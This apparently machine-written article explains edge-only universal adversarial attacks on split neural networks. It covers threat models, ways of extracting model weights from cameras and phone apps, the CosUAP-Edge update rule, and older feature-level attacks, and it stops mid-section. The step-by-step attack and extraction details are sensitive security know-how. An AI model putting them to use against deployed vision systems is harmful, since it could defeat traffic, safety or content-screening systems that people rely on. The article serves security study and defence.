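# Adversarial attacks from a compromised edge device that holds only the first layers of a split neural network

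## Split networks and adversarial perturbations

Split inference runs one trained neural network on two machines. A device near the sensor, such as a camera, computes the first layers and sends the server its intermediate features, which are the outputs of the last layer it computes. The server then computes the remaining layers and produces the answer. This lets weak hardware help run a large model, but it also leaves a working part of the model on a device that strangers may be able to open.

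An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a network produce a wrong output. The standard methods for computing one assume that the attacker has the whole network, can see its outputs, or has a similar network. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) examines what an attacker can do with only the first layers.

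### Cutting a classifier in two

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values x and returns a score for each class it knows; the highest score is its answer. Inside, it is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A chain can be cut anywhere. If the device runs every layer up to some chosen layer, the split point, and the server runs the rest, then

f(x) = f_cloud(f_edge(x)).

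The edge part f_edge turns the image into features h = f_edge(x), the device transmits h, and the cloud part f_cloud turns h into class scores. In this plain form the cut alters no weights, so the two machines together give the same answer as the uncut network. (Split learning is a different practice, in which several machines jointly train the parts; the subject here is a finished network in service.)

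Engineers split networks because running the whole network on either the device or a server has drawbacks. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, give the example of EfficientDet-D7, an object detector with 52 million parameters that takes seconds per run even on powerful embedded boards. Some networks are small enough for a phone, but the ones they cite lose up to 6.4% accuracy compared with a large classifier on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Sending every input to a server makes the system depend on the connection. LoRa, a long-range radio standard for small sensors, carries at most 37.5 kilobits per second, so an average ImageNet photograph, about 45 KB as a JPEG file, would take nearly ten seconds to send.

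In traffic monitoring, a typical case, a camera at a junction runs the early layers on each frame and sends the features to a cloud service for recognition. Eimon, Merlos and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision*, describe cities with thousands of such cameras and sensors, from different manufacturers, feeding shared systems for traffic control and public safety. An attacker can reach a camera in the street more easily than a server in a data centre.

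The response time of a split network is the sum of the computation time on the device, the transmission time for the features, and the computation time on the server. Moving the split point changes all three, so the best split point varies with the bandwidth and with how busy the device is. For this reason, *DS-Net* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that can switch between split points within milliseconds.

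Sometimes it is best to run the whole network on one side. Matsubara and colleagues report that this was true for most of the networks tested with Neurosurgeon, which they describe as the first system of this kind. Work on a later system, JointDNN, reached the opposite conclusion about time and energy. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Nadar, 2026) reports that most deployed systems still stream ordinary video and run the whole model remotely. That may change. According to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*, a format for transmitting features, Feature Coding for Machines, has reached the Draft International Standard stage at MPEG, the body behind the common video formats.

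### What crosses the network

Early in a network, features are usually larger than the image they come from. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. Its backbone, the stack of layers before the final classifier, has four main blocks, and Rossolini and colleagues split the network at the ends of these blocks. They label each split by edge depth, the share of the backbone that lies on the device.

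| Edge depth | Shape of the features (channels × height × width) | Numbers to send | Relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 256 × 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 5.3 times |
| 2/4 | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 2.7 times |
| 3/4 | 1,024 × 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 1.3 times |
| 4/4 | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 0.7 times |

The device sends fewer numbers than the image contains only at the last cut, where it has already done nearly all the computation. At 32 bits per number, the features at depth 1/4 are about seventy times the size of the average JPEG file. A cut as deep as the last one is still realistic, since MPEG describes an edge device that runs the backbone while the server runs only the head, the final task-specific part.

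To make an early cut practical, designers add a bottleneck, a narrow layer or small group of layers that compresses the features. An encoder on the device turns the features into a short code, and a decoder on the server expands the code into an approximation of them for the remaining layers to process. Accuracy can fall because the approximation is imperfect. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained bottleneck layer at the end of the device's part of the network as the usual arrangement.

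The *DS-Net* paper describes splitting the object detector YOLOv5 at its tenth layer, which requires the device to send several sets of features totaling 5,200 KB. Sending one set and reconstructing the others on the server reduces this to 400 KB, and strong compression reduces it to 6 KB. Accuracy on COCO, a general test of object detection, falls from 56.5% to 55.5% at 400 KB and 53.7% at 6 KB. The loss is larger on VisDrone, a set of images taken from drones, where accuracy falls from 35.4% to 33.4% and then 27.2%.

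Compression also takes computing power, which the device lacks. Eimon and colleagues tested the reference software for MPEG's format and found that it needed 85.14% fewer bits on average than compressed images or video for the same accuracy. But the encoder took on average 4.39 times as long to run as the layers the device was meant to avoid running. The encoder was faster only in object tracking, so by that measure many devices would do better to run the remaining layers themselves.

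Privacy is the other reason commonly given for splitting, but sending the server features instead of the image does not guarantee that the scene stays private. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) reconstructs images from the features of ConvNeXt, another image classifier, even after a privacy defence or heavy JPEG compression has altered those features. A plausible reconstruction is not always faithful, because the method fills in more of the image when the features carry less information.

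### Perturbations and their budget

Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly as y. An adversarial perturbation is an array δ of the same shape as x for which f(x + δ) gives some other label. Without a limit on δ this would be trivial, because the attacker could paint over the picture. The usual limit in this field is the l-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i| ≤ ε.

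The number ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 10/255, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by at most 10 up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To keep the image valid, the attacker clips any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Researchers first adopted such perturbation budgets to keep the change invisible to people. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues argue that the budgets are still justified when no person sees the image, because they describe a worst case for the system.

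To find a good δ, the attacker needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small; the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make it large. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that g_i measures how fast the loss rises as input value i rises. For small changes,

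L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + Σ g_i δ_i.

Each term of the sum is largest when δ_i has the maximum size ε and the same sign as g_i. This gives δ_i = ε · sign(g_i), where sign returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The loss then rises by about ε · Σ |g_i|. The sum has 150,528 terms for a ResNet50 input, so changes too faint to notice in any one pixel can together cause a wrong answer.

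The approximation holds only close to x, so the attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, clipping δ to between −ε and +ε after each step. Rossolini and colleagues use α = 2/255. With ε = 10/255, a pixel reaches its limit after five steps in the same direction.

This attack is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class y_t and lowers the loss measured against y_t, so the step takes a minus sign. The calculation then does not use the image's true label.

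### One pattern for many images

A perturbation computed for one image may have little effect on the next, and a camera produces many frames a second. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that a single small pattern can make a network misclassify most natural images. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns with a norm at most 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers about 80% of the time or more.

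The universal objective puts an average over inputs in place of the single image:

maximise over δ: E[L(f(x + δ), y)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where E stands for the expected value over images x, with their labels y, drawn from the kind of data the system meets. The attacker cannot compute that expectation exactly and uses a collection of sample images instead. Each update adds up the gradients over a batch B of them before taking the sign:

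δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(Σ_{x in B} ∇_δ L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, +ε).

Each pixel of the shared pattern moves in whichever direction raises the summed loss of the batch, even if that lowers the loss on some images. For the same perturbation budget, the best shared pattern can never raise the average loss more than separate patterns made for each image, and it usually raises it less. But the attacker only has to optimise the shared pattern once, offline, and can then attack each frame with a single addition.

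### What the attacker has to know

The update rule requires the gradient of f. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's full architecture and weights and computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training. Some white-box methods need very little besides the network. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes one by Mopuri and colleagues that uses no image data and maximises the average activation at several layers of the attacked network.

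In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's weights but can submit inputs and observe either the full confidence scores or only the chosen label. With scores, the attacker can change an input slightly and estimate the gradient from the resulting change in score. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* builds a universal perturbation without the substitute model that earlier black-box universal attacks relied on.

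That substitute is the basis of the transfer attack, which many papers also call black-box. The attacker trains or obtains a surrogate, a network meant to resemble the hidden one, computes δ on it with full white-box access, and applies δ to the real target. This often works, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their patterns transferred very well between networks, but success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In tests by Rossolini and colleagues, a universal pattern computed on ResNet50 itself cut that network's accuracy to 0.68%. A pattern computed on Wide-ResNet101, a similar network, left it at 8.7%, and one from the less similar MobileNetV2 left it at 45.24%. The attacker also needs suitable data to train a surrogate, or a suitable existing network, and may have neither if the target is a private commercial model.

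Now take the attacker who has opened the traffic camera. The chain rule of calculus shows what this person has and lacks. The gradient that every attack above needs is a product,

∇_δ L = J_edgeᵀ · ∇_h L(f_cloud(h), y), with h = f_edge(x + δ).

J_edge is the table of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel, and the attacker can compute it exactly from the layers on the device. The other factor, ∇_h L, shows which changes to the features would hurt the final answer, and it depends entirely on layers the attacker has never seen. A white-box attacker would compute both factors. A black-box attacker would estimate their product from the server's answers, but in the setting that Rossolini and colleagues study, the server sends no answers back to the device. A surrogate for the whole network would only approximate both factors, even though the attacker can already compute J_edge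 exactly.

An attacker who holds only the first layers can be described as gray-box. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge, and a presentation by Vassilev lists a gray-box class between white-box and black-box. The term means only that the attacker's knowledge is partial, and does not specify what to use in place of ∇_h L.

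## What a compromised device reveals and what it hides

Rossolini and colleagues define this partial knowledge in their edge-only threat model. A threat model lists what an attacker knows and can do, and an attack's results apply only to systems where those assumptions hold.

### The edge-only threat model

The attacker has the network's architecture and weights up to the split point. With these, the attacker can compute the output of every layer on the device for any image, and the gradient of anything calculated from those outputs.

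The attacker also has a small set of images, which need not come from the network's training data. An attacker who breaks into a camera may be able to copy frames as well as weights. For a targeted attack, the attacker sorts the images by eye according to whether they show the target class. In the experiments, the attacker had 50 images of the target class, 1,000 of other classes to compare them with, and another 1,000 for computing the perturbation.

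The attacker has neither the weights of the cloud part nor its predictions, and so cannot check whether an attack has worked. The attacker also does not know the full list of classes. A targeted attack starts from one class that the attacker believes is on the list.

In the main experiments, all the attacker's images came from ImageNet's validation set, which closely resembles the data used to train the networks. Rossolini and colleagues therefore repeated the targeted attack with the 1,000 comparison images drawn from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 16/255 and the first quarter of ResNet50's backbone on the device, the attack cut the network's accuracy to 21.56%, compared with 19.50% using ImageNet images. With the whole backbone on the device, accuracy fell to 16.12% with CIFAR-10 images and 6.71% with ImageNet images, so the CIFAR-10 images weakened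 the attack more at the deeper cut. The 50 target images still came from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work if the attacker also had poor examples of the target class.

The cloud layers may also be less secret than assumed in the threat model. The networks in these experiments are public, and anyone who found their exact weights on a device could download the remaining layers. Companies often adapt public networks, but that may not hide their origin. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that extracts an adapted model from an Android app, identifies the public model behind it and uses that public model to build targeted perturbations. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases on real apps. The edge-only threat model best describes an attacker who faces a privately trained network or fails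 to recognise a public one.

### How attackers get at the model

Rossolini and colleagues loaded public weights onto a data-centre processor rather than breaking into a device. The evidence that an attacker could obtain an edge part comes from other work, mostly on devices that run a complete model. The same extraction methods should work on an edge part, since it is also stored as a model file, but none of the extraction studies described here took apart a camera from a split system.

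*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by their access. Some can only submit inputs and see outputs, while others control software on the device, possibly remotely. Someone who holds the device can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use and try to make its processor skip a check by disturbing its operation. A laboratory can also open the chips. Holding a device does not automatically give an attacker control of the code that runs in its protected areas.

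In 2021, intruders gained access to 150,000 live cameras made by the security company Verkada, which had neglected basic measures such as strong, unique passwords. Besides the camera feeds, Oesch and colleagues list physical addresses, audio recordings and customers' WiFi credentials among what the intruders obtained, but not model weights.

Researchers have extracted the most models by copying the model file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study of more than 200,000 Android apps that extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app packages had a success rate of 48.81%, while methods that read a running app's memory or used side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did.

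Device makers sometimes publish the files themselves. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's public firmware images and their own devices. They could read the weights in 368 of these without breaking any encryption.

Many phone apps store models in formats that can run a network but not backpropagate through it, so an attacker who copies the file cannot always compute gradients from it. REOM, a tool that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, converted 92.6% of 244 such models into a form that supports backpropagation. White-box attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks. Those attackers had whole networks, so the 89% rate can't be used to predict how often attacks would succeed with only the first layers.

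An attacker learns less from side channels, which are physical by-products of computing, such as power use or radio emission, that vary with the data inside the chip. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that recovers weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small board for running neural networks. The attacker must have physical possession of the board, know the network's architecture, choose its inputs and record about 15 million measurements over ten days.

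Even that may overstate what is possible with a trained network. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated BarraCUDA's conditions, using random weights and supplying the correct earlier values at every step. At a matching noise level, they recovered the first layer with 85.76% bitwise accuracy, a measure of exact recovery. With a trained network and without the correct values supplied, accuracy fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

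Deeper layers are harder to recover even without noise. For VGG-11, a classifier with 11 layers to recover, Qaiss and colleagues needed 500 measurements to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. An attacker with limited time would therefore learn only the first layers, which is much the same position as the edge-only attacker's, even if the device runs the complete network.

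Some ways of observing a device reveal only the network's architecture. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), Hu, Liang and colleagues recorded which memory addresses a graphics processor used, without reading the data stored there. From this they worked out the types, sizes and connections of the layers, but not the weights. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of their targeted attacks from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%.

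Other ways of compromising the device reveal only features. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that keeps its first layers in protected hardware that leaks data slowly. An attacker could use the leak to extract the features, or the key that encrypts them on the link, but it would be too slow to extract all the weights.

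### Four attackers compared

The edge-only attacker differs from someone who eavesdrops on the link, alters its traffic, or attacks the service from outside.

| Attacker | Knows | Does not know | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-only | Edge weights, activations and gradients; a small set of images | Cloud weights, predictions, full list of classes | The input |
| Eavesdropper on the link | Features in transit; sometimes predictions | Weights on either side | Nothing on the link; inputs the attacker can supply |
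| Man in the middle on the link | Features in transit; other knowledge varies | Usually the cloud weights | The features before they reach the server |
| Ordinary black-box | Predictions for chosen inputs, or a similar network | The target's weights and features | The input |

An eavesdropper can learn a good deal from features alone. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reconstructs input images without access to the model, after training on fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues use intercepted features to train a surrogate for the whole network. Encrypting the link blocks the eavesdropper and the man in the middle unless they obtain the key, but it does not hinder the edge-only attacker, who can compute the features of any image on a private copy of the edge part.

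### Why not send a false picture?

An attacker who controls a traffic camera could replay old footage of an empty junction, or send features from a different scene to the server. Neither attack requires a gradient or has to stay within a perturbation budget of 10/255, which raises the question of why an attacker would compute a subtle perturbation instead.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal without making the model mislabel anything, research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security. Replaying old footage is one such way, since the network can label every old frame correctly.

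Some evidence supports the objection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that injects code into the step that prepares an image for the model. It compromised 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients.

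An attacker can read a model without being able to control the device that runs it. Apple's system files are an example. Agyemang and colleagues explain that the system volume is read-only while the device runs, and that the device checks the volume's seal at start-up, so changes do not normally survive a restart. Yet anyone can download the firmware and read the unencrypted models in it without controlling anyone's phone. The memory-address recordings by Hu and colleagues were also purely passive. Similarly, an attacker who has a camera for an hour may manage to copy its storage but fail to install software that stays there unnoticed.

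An attacker can use what they read from one device against others, which Hu and colleagues called "Hack-one, Attack-All-Others". If thousands of cameras run the same edge part and send their features to the same cloud part, an attacker who dismantles one camera knows the first layers of all of them. Oesch and colleagues make the same argument about fleets of identical devices, as do Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. Identical files are common in practice. Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 iPad model files of one type matched their iPhone counterparts byte for byte. Three copies of one text-message filter also gave identical outputs when attacked with the same altered messages.

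A universal perturbation suits this use because the attacker cannot see the other cameras' frames and needs a pattern that works on most of them. Once the pattern is on the input, the attacker also no longer needs to control the device. For example, a patterned film over a lens would stay there after the attacker had left.

For street cameras, though, the reply is weak because the attacker has to get the pattern onto the input. Rossolini and colleagues added their patterns directly to the pixel values of digital images. A film or a printed pattern would have to survive the camera's optics and changes in light, which they did not test. The attacker could instead break into the other camera and add the pattern to its frames, but then the objection applies in full again, because someone who can alter every frame can usually replace the frames entirely.

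The reply is much stronger where devices accept image files from strangers. Suppose a phone app runs the first layers of a network on every picture its user receives, and sends the features to a server that looks for banned content. The attacker takes apart their own copy of the app, computes a pattern, adds it to a picture and sends the picture to someone else. The recipient's phone and the server process the picture as usual, and the attacker doesn't need to control either. Agyemang and colleagues consider this kind of attacker, among others, though the models they studied run entirely on the device.

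The reply does not apply to a single installation that has its own private model and is under an attacker's lasting control. It is also weak when the attacker only wants to block the camera's view, since covering the lens would be enough. A small perturbation budget makes most sense when people watch the same images, because the scene still looks normal to them while recognition fails. If the server receives only features and nobody looks at the frames, the attack is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call the unconstrained case, in which the attacker may use any input.

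### When predictions return to the device

In traffic monitoring, it is reasonable to assume that the device never sees a prediction, because the server can send its results to a control room instead of the camera. Many other split systems return predictions to the device. A phone app that identifies plants, for example, needs the result to show the user. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes a typical system as one that returns the output to the user, and in *Position Matters* (2026) the cloud part returns the scores for every class.

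If the device receives predictions, the attacker can test patterns before using them, discard those that fail and pick a target class that is easy to reach. Full scores also reveal the number of classes. If the device receives only the top label, the attacker can still collect class names by submitting varied images. An attacker who sees predictions can also use every edge-only attack, so results obtained without feedback understate what this attacker could do.

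Scores also let the attacker estimate ∇_h L, the factor that the cloud part hides. An attacker who can send chosen features to the server can change one feature at a time, watch the score and multiply the resulting estimate by the exact J_edgeᵀ. This can take more queries than ignoring the edge weights and changing one pixel value at a time. With ResNet50 at edge depth 1/4, each image has 802,816 features to test but only 150,528 pixel values. Testing features takes fewer queries only at depth 4/4, where there are 100,352 of them. Practical attacks, such as that of Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, avoid exhaustive testing by using a surrogate to choose which changes to try.

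An attacker may be able to learn the system's predictions even if they are never sent to the device. For example, if a recognition system opens a gate for permitted vehicles, anyone nearby can see what it decided. Each attempt is slow and reveals only whether the gate opened, but that is enough to find out whether a finished pattern works.

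## Pushing early features away from their clean values

The untargeted edge-only attack searches for one pattern that makes the edge part's features for a perturbed image as different as possible from those for the clean image. The attacker can measure this difference on the device, but cannot measure how wrong the network's answer is without seeing its predictions. The attacker therefore relies on the cloud layers, which were trained on clean features, to give wrong outputs for the altered ones. Rossolini and colleagues call this attack CosUAP-Edge, after an earlier method for whole networks (UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation).

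### The algorithm

The attack compares features by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b,

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂),

where ‖a‖₂ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the directions separate. Doubling every entry of b changes nothing, so the measure ignores an overall rise or fall in the features. For a classifier's final scores this makes sense, because doubling every score leaves the same class on top. For hidden features it is only roughly right, since later layers usually add constants that do not double.

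The attacker measures the cosine at each key layer on the device, meaning the end of each quarter of the backbone up to the split point. At edge depth 2/4 there are two key layers. Write f^l(x) for the features at key layer l. One update of the pattern δ then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch B of clean images through the edge part and store f^l(x) at every key layer.
2. Add the current δ to the same images, run them again, and compute the cosine between the clean and perturbed features at every key layer.
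3. Backpropagate to get the gradient of each cosine with respect to δ, and divide each gradient by its own length.
4. Add up the results over layers and images, step against the sign of the total, and clip δ to the budget.

Steps 2 and 3, with the sum over layers, give a combined gradient for one image:

Φ(x, δ) = Σ_{l in L_edge} ∇_δ cos(f^l(x), f^l(x + δ)) / ‖∇_δ cos(f^l(x), f^l(x + δ))‖₂,

where L_edge is the set of key layers on the device. The update is

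δ_{t+1} = clip(δ_t − α · sign(Σ_{x in B} Φ(x, δ_t)), −ε, +ε).

The minus sign makes the update lower the cosine similarity. Summing over the batch makes the pattern universal, and the sign step and clipping are standard in l-infinity attacks. In the chain rule, the attacker still multiplies by the exact J_edgeᵀ, but replaces the unknown ∇_h L with the gradient of the cosine similarity, which can be computed without the cloud layers.

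Each gradient is divided by its length because gradients from different depths differ in size. If one layer's gradient had length 0.1 and another's 0.001, the second would contribute little to the plain sum. After division, both have length 1. Division also stops a few images from dominating the batch, which seems to help even when there are no layers to balance. When Rossolini and colleagues tested normalisation in their targeted attack, it lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 37.01% to 33.13% at edge depth 1/4, where there is only one key layer.

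In the experiments, the attacker went through the 1,000 optimisation images at most 20 times in batches of 100, for a maximum of 200 updates. With a budget of 10/255, a pixel can reach its limit after five updates, so most of the search consists of moving pixels between their upper and lower limits.

The attacker doesn't need labels for the images, the 50 sorted pictures of a target class, or any guess at the class list. Each update takes less computation than in a white-box universal attack, because the gradient passes through only part of the network.

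### Why the search cannot start at zero

The obvious starting point is δ = 0, no perturbation at all, but there the clean and perturbed features are identical and the cosine is at its maximum of 1. At a smooth maximum the gradient is zero. With h for the clean features and h′ for the perturbed ones,

∇_h′ cos(h, h′) = (1/‖h′‖₂) · (h/‖h‖₂ − cos(h, h′) · h′/‖h′‖₂).

When h′ = h, the two terms in the second bracket cancel. Multiplying by J_edgeᵀ still gives zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pattern never changes. The normalised version is worse because it divides zero by zero.

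The attack that CosUAP-Edge is named after has the same problem as published. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that starts the pattern at zero, yet the resulting patterns work very well. Something must move the pattern off zero in practice, and rounding error is a likely cause. A computer may return a gradient of one hundred-millionth where the exact answer is zero, and the sign function turns even that into a full step. An attacker can avoid relying on rounding error by starting from small random values. Two older attacks on internal features, described below, start from random noise that fills the whole budget.

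The starting perturbation can determine the direction of the search as well as whether it begins. The loss being minimized peaks at zero perturbation, so the direction of descent depends on which side of zero the search starts.

### Two features and a hidden rule

A network with two input values and two features shows both this and the main weakness of the method. Let the edge part compute

h1 = ReLU(4x1 − 2x2) and h2 = ReLU(−2x1 + 4x2),

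where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The cloud part, which the attacker never sees, answers A if h1 exceeds h2 and B otherwise. The image x = (0.55, 0.50) gives h = (1.2, 0.9), so the answer is A. With a budget of 0.05, these are the results at the four corners of the permitted range:

| Pattern | Perturbed image | Features | Cosine with clean features | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
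| (−0.05, +0.05) | (0.50, 0.55) | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.960 | B |
| (+0.05, −0.05) | (0.60, 0.45) | (1.5, 0.6) | 0.966 | A |
| (+0.05, +0.05) | (0.60, 0.55) | (1.3, 1.0) | 0.9999 | A |
| (−0.05, −0.05) | (0.50, 0.45) | (1.1, 0.8) | 0.9999 | A |

The attacker can compute every column except the last. The two patterns that change both inputs in the same direction hardly turn the features, so the attacker can correctly rule them out using the cosine. The other two patterns have nearly the same cosine, although one succeeds and the other pushes the image deeper into class A. The attacker can measure how far the features have moved but can't tell which side of the boundary they are on.

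A search that starts at (−0.01, 0) and takes steps of 0.02 reaches (−0.05, +0.05) in three updates and changes the answer. If it starts at (+0.01, 0), it reaches (+0.05, −0.05) and fails. An attacker could try many starts and keep the pattern with the lowest cosine, but here that pattern succeeds only by luck. If the hidden rule were instead to answer A when h1 is less than twice h2, and B otherwise, the clean image would still be an A and every cosine in the table would be the same, but the first pattern would leave the answer at A and the second would change it to B.

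A second image, x = (0.50, 0.55), has features (0.9, 1.2), and its answer under the original rule is already B. The pattern (−0.05, +0.05) changes its features to (0.6, 1.5), with a cosine of 0.966, and the answer stays B. So the pattern moves the features of both images a long way but produces only one error. The opposite pattern would change the second image's answer to A and leave the first image's answer unchanged. Even an attacker with the whole network could not change both answers with one pattern within the budget, because one answer changes only if x1 falls relative to x2 and the other only if it rises.

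Real universal patterns also tend to push images towards one answer. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used all the layers of VGG16, another common classifier, to make an untargeted pattern that changed the predictions for 97.4% of images. The network labelled 90.1% of all images "brain coral", a class the researchers had not chosen. When they gave the network the pattern alone, its ranking of the classes almost matched the average ranking for perturbed images, so the faint pattern influenced the scores more than the photographs did.

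A blind search is more likely to succeed in a large network than the small example suggests. With two features, the feature vector can turn in only two directions, and one leads away from the only decision boundary. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes, so a large turn in almost any direction has a better chance of crossing into one of them. How often this happens at each depth has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from a low cosine similarity.

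### Earlier attacks on internal features

Attacks that aim at features rather than answers are older than the edge-only setting, and their inventors had a different shortage in mind. They assumed that the attacker had the network but lacked its training images. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, fed the perturbation into the network by itself, with no photograph underneath, and adjusted it to make the layers respond as strongly as possible. Their loss was

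−log(m_1(δ) · m_2(δ) · … · m_K(δ)),

where m_i(δ) is the mean activation at layer i after the ReLU. Spurious activity in one layer misleads the next, and the disturbance accumulates until the classifier fails.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, each layer contributes the gradient of log m_i, which is the gradient of m_i divided by m_i. Each layer's contribution therefore depends on the percentage increase in m_i, so a layer with large activations cannot dominate one with small activations. The normalisation in CosUAP-Edge serves much the same purpose.

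With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, Mopuri and Garg's attack had a fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes) of 81.59% on the small network VGG-F but only 47.10% on VGG-16. The attack does not learn from images, which is a clear advantage when ImageNet pictures are not available. On GoogLeNet its fooling rate was 56.44%, compared with 28.17% for the original universal attack when that attack learned from photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet pictures.

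*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) replaced the mean activation with the Euclidean length of the whole activation vector. In the first method, the network's input during the search was the pattern alone, with values between −10 and +10, but in use the pattern is added to an image with values up to 255. To reduce this mismatch, the researchers tried adding the pattern during the search to random noise with the brightness range of real images, and then to real images. On ResNet-152, the fooling rate was 29.78% with the pattern alone, 37.3% with noise and 66.68% with images from the training set. Using random noise of the same budget in place of the pattern gave a fooling rate of 8.99%.

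These results give the edge-only attacker a good reason to use images, even though a loss on features can be computed without them. The same loss also worked on networks that label every pixel or estimate the distance to each point in a scene, so it would help an attacker who has opened a camera but does not know what the server does with its features.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues introduced a cosine similarity loss, cos(k(x), k(x + δ)), where k(x) is the list of class scores from the network's last layer. The loss compares the scores for an image with and without the pattern δ, so it needs no correct labels, unlike most universal attacks that learn from images. It did about as well as or better than the attacks that used labels. Optimising a pattern took around a minute, compared with several hours for the original universal attack.

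Their tests also show that an attacker may need only a few images. With 64 pictures, varied by cropping, rotating and flipping, the fooling rate was 96.0% on VGG16 and 91.8% on ResNet50. With no photographs, only artificial pictures made of jigsaw-like blocks, the rate averaged 84.08% over five networks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also trained a pattern only on photographs of quilts. It still fooled VGG16 on 91.8% of images from all classes, though on ResNet152 the rate dropped from 90.2% to 77.6%. This suggests the attack might work even if the attacker's only pictures are near-identical frames from one road junction, but all of these tests used the complete network.

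*FG-UAP* (2022) moved the cosine similarity from the class scores to the features of the last layer. Applying it to the layers before a split point would be a small further change.

| Attack | What it does to the network's response | Images it learns from | What it needs from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopuri and Garg | Raises mean activations | None | All convolution layers; predictions to help pick the final pattern |
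| Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu | Raises the length of the activations | None, noise or real images | All convolution layers or block outputs; predictions to decide when to stop |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues | Lowers the cosine of the class scores | Unlabelled, real or artificial | The whole network |
| *FG-UAP* | Lowers the cosine of the last layer's features | Unlabelled | All layers up to those features |
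| CosUAP-Edge | Lowers the cosine at each key layer on the device | Unlabelled | The layers up to the split point |

The first two attacks left the final classifier out of their loss, so an attacker on the device could compute much the same loss at edge depth 4/4. But both methods chose among candidate patterns using the network's predictions on 1,000 separate images. An edge-only attacker has neither the later layers nor those predictions, so it can only stop when the cosine levels off or after a fixed number of passes.

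*TRM-UAP* (2023) has access to a full network but optimises its pattern only on low-level features, because these are more generic and the pattern then transfers better to other networks. If early layers in different networks detect similar features, a pattern that disrupts those features should also work on unseen networks. The edge-only attacker's problem is easier in one respect, because the layers the attacker cannot see were trained on the same features that the attack disrupts.

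Zhang, Benz and colleagues, however, measured how closely the perturbed features of VGG16 resembled the clean ones at each layer, using a pattern made with the whole network. The photograph dominated the features in the first few layers, and the pattern dominated only in later ones. An attacker who can see the whole network therefore makes only a modest change to the early features, which is enough if the later layers amplify it. CosUAP-Edge makes the early change as large as it can because the attacker cannot know which changes the later layers will amplify, and much of the allowed perturbation may go into changes that those layers suppress.

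### Why shallow layers produce fine patterns

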